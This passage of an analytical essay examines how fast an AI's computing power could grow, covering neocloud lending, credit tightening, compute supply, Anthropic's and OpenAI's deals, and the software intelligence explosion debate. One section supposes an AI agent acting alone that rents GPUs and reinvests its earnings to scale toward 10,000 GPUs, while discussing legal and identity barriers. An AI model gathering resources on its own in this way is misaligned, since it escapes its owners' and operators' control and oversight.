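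The loan terms also limit an operator's ability to lower its tenants' rent later. One of CoreWeave's agreements requires the company to keep to the original repayment schedule even if a customer negotiates a lower rent, unless the lenders agree otherwise. If an AI's owner lost income and negotiated a lower rent, the operator would have to cover the difference from other funds.

### When credit tightens

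In autumn 2026, investors became much less willing to lend to some of these companies. CoreWeave had sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October, their price had fallen so far that a buyer could get a yield of 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. CoreWeave's interest payments on those bonds stayed the same, but to sell more it would have had to offer a yield of roughly 15%. Insuring $100 of its debt against default cost about $12 a year, based on figures in KSL's *Private credit roundup*.

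Neocloud shares fell at the same time. In one week of October, CoreWeave and Nebius each lost about 15% and IREN 14%, according to Mint's *The riskiest corner of the AI trade is crashing into higher rates*. Nebius then lost 53% in a month, as International Business Times' *Nebius Stock Plunges 11% Toward 52-Week Low* (2026) reported in late November. It had told investors that some data-centre capacity would arrive late and that it would spend $40 billion to $45 billion in 2027, at least 12 times its expected revenue for 2026. At $78 a share, Nebius would have to sell nearly four times as many shares to raise the same amount as at its high of $300.

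Doubts about demand for AI were only one reason. Inflation had pushed up interest rates across the economy, and CoreWeave had come to need a great deal of money. In the third quarter it paid $846 million in interest, four times its operating income. CreditSights, a research firm cited by Mint, expected it to use up about $80 billion of cash over three and a half years. David Busch, an investment manager, thought the bond prices reflected a higher risk of default, not necessarily weaker demand for computing power.

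CoreWeave responded by changing where it gets its money. It doesn't plan to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 unless yields fall. Such debt brought in $14.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so this is a large change. According to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator expects customer prepayments and hardware partners such as Nvidia to cover most of the company's spending in 2027. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results.

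This moves part of the problem to the tenants. If an AI's owner has to prepay a whole three-year lease instead of a quarter of it, its doubling time at v = 2 rises from 6.6 months to about 13, even with V and P unchanged. An owner with a lot of cash would gain, because it could offer prepayments that its competitors can't afford.

Loans backed by a strong tenant's contract became only slightly more expensive. CoreWeave had paid about 5.9% on its March loan and expected to pay 7% to 7.5% on the next, reportedly about $4.5 billion secured on chips and a Meta contract. It expected the new loan to cover more than 90% of the spending. The yield on CoreWeave's own bonds rose by more than six percentage points over the autumn.

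The largest technology companies could still borrow. Goldman Sachs counted $67 billion in AI-related bonds sold over a few weeks starting on 29 October, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, which relays a CNBC report. Bank of America expected AI-related borrowing to grow by 31% in 2027 and shrink by 23% in 2028. If credit tightens further, an AI developer may depend even more on a partner such as Google or Microsoft to guarantee its leases, and that partner will want something in return.

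### An AI agent as the customer

An AI agent acting alone has almost none of this help. Neither American nor British law treats an AI system as a person, so an agent can't own money, owe a debt or be a party to a contract. Utah and Idaho have passed laws that expressly deny AI legal personhood.

Software can make a valid contract on somebody's behalf. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no human reviews it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If an agent rents GPUs through a company's cloud account, the company owes the rent. It also owns what the agent earns, and it can close the account.

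An agent also cannot take a company's place by running one. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be human. A company can let an agent make purchases, but the directors remain responsible for the company, and creditors can claim the company's assets.

Banks and operators also want to know who their customers are. American banks have to verify the identity of anyone who opens an account. Operators want to be paid, and sanctions and export controls restrict whom they may serve. An operator may only briefly check a customer who rents one GPU with a payment card, but before it reserves thousands of GPUs for a company, it will want to know who owns the company and whether it can pay.

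Borrowing is even harder for an AI agent, because a lender would find no credit history, no property to seize and nobody to sue. Young neocloud companies have a milder version of this problem. They have real offices and directors, but often can't lease a data centre until Google or Nvidia guarantees the rent. A person or company that guaranteed an agent's debts would presumably want control over its spending.

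Without credit, an agent can spend only the money its account holder lets it use. At $3 per GPU-hour, one GPU costs about $2,190 a month. If the agent needs only one GPU to run and reinvests everything it earns, it would take about eight years to reach 10,000 GPUs if each dollar of rent brings in $1.10 (v = 1.1), and 13 months if each dollar brings in $2 (v = 2). By then its rent would be nearly $22 million a month, enough to give its operators good reason to find out who was paying.

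A single bad month could also end the process. A company can borrow to cover the rent when a customer pays late, but an agent with an empty account loses its machines and can't do the work that would earn the next payment.

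## How fast an AI's computing power could grow over days, months and years

To use more computing power, an AI's owner needs money, somebody willing to sell, and machines that are running by the time it wants them. If any one of these runs short, having plenty of the others doesn't help. The capacity it can add in a given period is therefore

capacity added = min(B/k, A, U)

where B is the money it can spend in that period, k is the cash it has to put down for each chip, A is the suitable capacity on offer, and U is the capacity it can power, install and put to work before the period ends. "Min" means the smallest of the three.

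### What runs short first

Over a few days, a large company runs out of machines to rent long before it runs out of money. On the earlier estimate, a buyer could get between 24,000 and 384,000 H100-equivalents within a week, mostly from unsold hourly capacity. Renting them for a week at $3 per GPU-hour would cost between $12 million and $194 million. An AI agent with $10,000 would run out of money first, since that pays for only about 140 GPUs for a day.

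Over a few months, leases expire and tenants sublet, which raises the computing power available to rent to between 120,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. Renting the larger number for three months would cost nearly $8 billion, so cost would limit all but the richest buyers.

Over one to two years, new chips matter more than old leases, so the buyer's growth depends on how many new chips it can get and whether it has powered buildings to put them in. Anthropic recently paid $3.4 billion to take over orders for about 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar gas generators from San Antonio-based OnePWR, according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). That is about $2 million per megawatt. The purchase moved Anthropic up the queue but didn't add to the number of generators on order.

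Over longer periods, the limit is how fast the world can build chip factories and power supplies. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh that he expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026, 50 in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90 to 100 in 2029. A buyer that already gets most of each year's new machines can't add computing power much faster than this, however much it earns.

### Taking a share of the new machines

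Suppose a buyer holds 5% of the world's machines and the world's stock triples in a year. For every 100 machines at the start, the buyer has five, and 200 more arrive during the year. If it gets 5% of the new machines, it ends with 15 and has grown threefold. If it gets 20%, it ends with 45 and has grown ninefold. If it gets half, it ends with 105 and has grown 21-fold. In general, its capacity multiplies by

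1 + a(g − 1)/s

where s is the buyer's share of the stock at the start, g is the factor by which the stock grows, and a is the buyer's share of the additions.

The buyer might also take over machines when other tenants' leases end. On the earlier estimate, it could get 3 to 22 of the original 100 machines in a year from existing tenants and idle capacity.

| Share of new machines | Growth from new machines alone | With existing machines, cautious case | With existing machines, generous case |
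|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3-fold | 3.6-fold | 7.4-fold |
| 20% | 9-fold | 9.6-fold | 13.4-fold |
| 50% | 21-fold | 21.6-fold | 25.4-fold |

In the generous case, existing machines more than double the growth of a buyer that gets 5% of the new ones, but they increase the growth of a buyer that gets half by only about a fifth. They therefore matter most to a company that chip makers serve last.

The highest growth rates last only a year. If the stock triples again and the buyer again gets half of the new machines, the buyer's computing power grows only 3.9-fold, because the buyer starts the year with 35% of the stock instead of 5%. Eventually the buyer's computing power can grow only as fast as the stock does.

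The assumptions matter about equally. In the ninefold case, any one of these changes cuts growth to fivefold: the buyer gets 10% of the new machines instead of 20%, the buyer starts with 10% of the stock, the stock only doubles, or the buyer waits six months for its first new machines and they arrive at an even rate. The share of new machines is probably the hardest of these to predict, because it depends on what the buyer and its rivals can pay.

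A buyer with 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of a stock of 20 million, would need 8 million more to take 20% of the next 40 million added. If it leased them for three years at $3 per GPU-hour and paid a quarter of the total rent in advance, the deposits would total about $158 billion. If each dollar of rent brings in $2 of revenue, its original machines make about $26 billion a year after rent, so it would need investors or lenders for most of the deposits. If each dollar brings in $15, those machines make about $368 billion a year after rent, and the buyer could pay the deposits itself.

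### Anthropic's revenue outgrew its machines

Anthropic is the best real test of how fast an AI company's computing power can grow. Dwarkesh estimates that its revenue has grown about tenfold a year, while laboratories' computing power has grown about threefold. Dylan Patel says Anthropic had a little under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and will have more than 5 by the end. An increase of 3 gigawatts would be a tenth of what the world is adding this year. He also says that OpenAI and Anthropic together are getting about 30% of the additions. That would be 9 gigawatts, which would bring their average to more than 6.

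Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) compares its figures for the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All spending on computing | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
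| Spending on serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |

Each dollar Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later. Most of the revenue growth therefore came from earning more with each machine. These figures measure spending and revenue, so they are only a rough guide to how many machines Anthropic had.

The company says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered many of the machines it used in early 2026 back when it was a much smaller business. It couldn't quickly add more when demand jumped.

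### From signing to use

Anthropic has since signed up for far more capacity than it can use yet. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* puts the value of the deals in its title. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of the same reporting, gives the total capacity as 14.8 gigawatts, nearly three times what Anthropic is due to have running at the end of 2026. The wait depends mainly on whether the machines already exist:

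| Agreed or reported | Supplier | Size | Start of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | From May 2026, over ten years |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts | From 2027 |
| May 2026 | SpaceX | 300 megawatts, enlarged later | Almost at once, with the full enlarged capacity due in December 2026 |
| July 2026 | AMD | $5 billion | From 2027 |
| August 2026 | Nscale | 460 megawatts | End of 2027 |

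SpaceX could deliver quickly because it had a finished data centre with spare capacity. The Google chips described in The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* take at least eight months to start arriving, and deliveries are expected to continue until 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Nscale must first open its West Virginia site, according to ITPro's *Reports* (2026), so Anthropic will get no computing power from that deal for about 16 months.

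Some other deals are less certain. Within a week of the Nscale report, news came of a $35 billion deal with the cloud company Lambda for about 350 megawatts in Texas. Either side can cancel most of it if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on the building in time.

### Customers wait while the money sits in the bank

Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes how Anthropic coped with the shortage of computing power in the spring of 2026. AI companies, especially Anthropic, were tightening usage limits or replacing flat monthly prices with charges based on use. Anthropic's services failed unusually often. At least three times, its attempts to save computing power accidentally made Claude Code, its programming agent, less capable, once for more than a month.

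The rationing eased when the SpaceX machines became available. Anthropic doubled many subscribers' five-hour usage limits for Claude Code and removed a peak-hour restriction, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic just made a staggering $35 billion bet on Claude* (2026).

Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it had. Lack of cash can't explain why this shortage continued. At the end of June, the company still had about $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, as thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, though some of that cash was presumably for machines it had already ordered.

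Anthropic's third-quarter results give an idea of how much computing power a large company can get at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that spending $5 billion on extra computing power turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss. At the $5.27 and $11.46 per GPU-hour that Anthropic and Google pay SpaceX, $5 billion would rent between 200,000 and 430,000 GPUs for three months. That is within the earlier estimate of 120,000 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, though newer chips count for more than one H100 each, and some of the money may have gone to SpaceX itself.

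Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) also reports the slowdown. thezvi attributes it partly to strong competition from OpenAI and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. A company that adds machines won't earn much more revenue from them if customers prefer another company's AI.

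Money could become the tighter limit later. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice its revenue at the second-quarter rate. By the end of October, revenue had reached a rate of $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. If revenue stayed at that rate, it wouldn't cover the five deals. Apart from the SpaceX leases, Anthropic can leave most of its deals only if the supplier fails to meet its obligations.

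### OpenAI grew at a similar rate

OpenAI also had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and should have more than 5 by the end of the year, but it started with much more revenue than Anthropic. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, compared with Anthropic's $4.6 billion. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, so it relied heavily on investors' money to pay for its machines.

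The two companies therefore entered 2026 with nearly the same capacity even though one earned almost three times as much as the other. Investors' willingness to pay for machines in advance and suppliers' ability to deliver them seem to explain the growth better than current earnings do.

OpenAI had also ordered computing power earlier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed data-centre deals aggressively before the shortage. Second Thoughts cites a spring 2026 estimate that OpenAI had contracted for twice as much future capacity as Anthropic. Those contracts may have spared OpenAI's customers some of the rationing that Anthropic's customers went through.

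### What a more capable AI might change

These two records may understate what a more capable AI could do. The Information reports that demand for Claude Code took Anthropic by surprise. A company that knew a year in advance how much its next AI would earn could order the machines before release, and might turn away fewer customers.

A more profitable AI could also pay more for computing power. Dylan Patel thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a year per megawatt to get about 70% of the machines added in 2028, compared with the usual $10 million to $15 million today. He thinks they could afford that if each megawatt brought in $100 million or more. Operators would then have little reason to use their machines for anything else.

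But Anthropic had advantages that a newcomer would lack. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in it and sell it computing power. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also spent years building software to divide its work between different makers' chips. And a newcomer couldn't count on finding another cluster like Colossus 1.

Both developers also started with a small share of the world's machines. If they have about 12 gigawatts between them at the end of 2026 and keep tripling each year, they will have 36 at the end of 2027 and 108 at the end of 2028. In 2027 they would need 24 of the 50 gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the world to add, or 48%, which is within his forecast of 40% to 50%. In 2028 they would need another 72 gigawatts, more than the 70 he expects the whole world to add.

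Tripling could continue somewhat longer if we count calculations instead of gigawatts. Dylan Patel says that the newest chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. He forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the world's usable computing power by late 2028, but he names several things that could prevent this, including Google, Meta or Amazon refusing to sell that much.

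### More work from the same machines

A developer that can't get more machines can make its software more efficient instead. Second Thoughts estimates that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year, the same rate that Milkweed used. If a developer also tripled its number of machines, it could do 30 times as much work at last year's level of ability.

Recent releases have brought smaller gains of the same kind. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. It attributes the savings to lower prices and greater efficiency, and says it preserved its margins. If the computing needed for each task fell by the same percentages, the same machines could do about 1.7 times as many tasks with Opus 5.5 and 1.3 times as many with Fable 5.1.

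Such an efficiency gain can add more effective computing power than a buyer could rent in the same time. If OpenAI had made all its work 1.7 times as efficient at the end of 2025, the effect would have been like adding roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as many as it could rent in three months under the generous estimate.

A tenfold fall in cost doesn't raise revenue per machine tenfold, because competition passes much of the gain on to customers. The newest models also tend to need more computing. Second Thoughts quotes the writer Anton Leicht as saying that the best available models have been getting more expensive for years, even though any given ability quickly becomes cheap. An owner that uses its efficiency gains to run a larger model may run no more copies than before.

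### Could software keep improving on fixed hardware?

Efficiency might improve much faster if AI did the research. Better software would let the same machines run more or better AI researchers, which would improve the software again. The research organisation Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for progress that keeps accelerating in this way without new hardware.

Sceptics reply that researchers have to test their ideas, and that testing AI software takes a lot of computing power. A million AI researchers would therefore spend most of their time waiting for computers. New ideas also get harder to find, so each further improvement would need more tests.

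Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this objection with a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of research that AI does. α is the weight given to computing power, which Forethought sets at one half, and ρ measures how well research labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, progress requires both. With K fixed at 1, the term L^ρ then shrinks towards zero as L grows, so progress can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times today's speed.

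| ρ | Speed with 100 times as much research labour | With 1,000 times as much | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI made the sceptics' case by citing a study of American manufacturing whose results imply a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, progress could never reach six times its current speed. Epoch AI thought a software-driven acceleration would then fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also said nobody had a good estimate of ρ for AI research itself.

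Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

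It also argues that sceptics are wrong to assume that a fixed stock of machines can run only a fixed number of useful experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same machines can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic might answer that only experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs matter, because small models can mislead. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips can run has fallen over the past ten years, since training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, and progress hasn't slowed. But the total amount of computing still grew enormously over that period, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if it stopped growing.

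Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to zero. Forethought cites the economist Chad Jones's explanation that companies eventually invent methods that suit the labour and machines they have. This may take people decades, but Forethought thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also seek improvements that need few experiments, such as better ways of combining existing models with other software.

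Forethought's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would allow a large acceleration before hardware becomes a serious constraint. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that, on fixed hardware, effective training compute (which counts better software as extra hardware) grows 100,000-fold within a year. Forethought calls its work a rough research note and says it could change its mind.

The argument depends heavily on its claim that a ceiling of less than ten times today's speed is implausible. Forethought bases this claim on its own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Nobody has measured the ceiling, and Epoch AI's figure from manufacturing doesn't measure it.

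In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used about two-thirds of its computing budget for training, research and internal work, even though it didn't have enough computing power for its customers. This suggests that its researchers still want more machines. It shows how valuable computing is to research today, but not how far AI researchers could learn to manage without it.

### Weeks or years

People who expect very fast growth usually think it will come from machines that already exist, better software, or robots that could build more machines. Holden Karnofsky, for example, imagines AIs quickly earning money and renting hardware, while Forethought's scenario needs no new hardware, so neither scenario requires waiting for a chip factory to be built.

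Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2010 paper on hardware overhang, thinks physical production could also speed up enormously. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he describes an economy in which robots and AI do nearly all the work and build more robots, chips and power plants. Some living things can copy themselves in days, so he thinks a few months might be a conservative estimate of how long this economy would take to copy itself.

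He considers the objection that nobody could build a hundred or a thousand times faster than today. The 8 billion people alive now produce far more than a thousand times as much as the roughly 10 million people who once lived with stone axes. A much larger population of robots could likewise build more power plants.

Shulman also expects computing power to become more valuable as AI becomes able to do more jobs. In the past, he says, each doubling of computing power brought the computer industry only about a fifth of a doubling in revenue, because computers could do only a few of the economy's tasks. He expects that to rise to a full doubling or more. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold while its computing power tripled, which is about two doublings of revenue for each doubling of computing power. But Anthropic was also improving its models and may have taken customers from other companies,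 so the whole industry may not be able to do the same.

People who expect growth to take years point to companies far up the supply chain. Dylan Patel cites Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's lithography machines. Earlier in 2026, he says, Zeiss didn't think it needed to make enough mirrors for 100 machines a year. It now plans to reach that number by 2030, though he thinks demand for AI would justify more.

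Dwarkesh doubts that such a profitable shortage could last. He estimates that $6 billion spent on a chip factory lets it produce a gigawatt of AI chips every year, and that each gigawatt can earn $100 billion a year. Over five years, the first year's chips would earn for five years, the next year's for four, and so on, for a total of about $1.5 trillion. Even if half of that went to other companies, the revenue would be more than 100 times the $6 billion investment, so somebody should be willing to pay for more mirrors.

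Dylan Patel agrees that giving Carl Zeiss $10 billion to expand would make a difference. He doesn't expect anyone to do that in 2026, 2027 or 2028, partly because every other company in the supply chain would need money to expand too. AI laboratories may take in hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, but he expects the industry to spend about $2 trillion that year on data centres, chips, factories and power. An AI that earned far more could pay for some of the expansion itself, but Zeiss's mirrors would still take time to make.

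The two sides also differ about politics. Shulman accepts that rich countries often block the construction of homes, factories and power plants, but notes how quickly cities have grown in China and Dubai. He expects more places to allow fast construction when the rewards are much larger. Dylan Patel sees the opposite in parts of the United States, citing bans, moratoriums and proposed charges on data centres in New York, Texas and Ohio.
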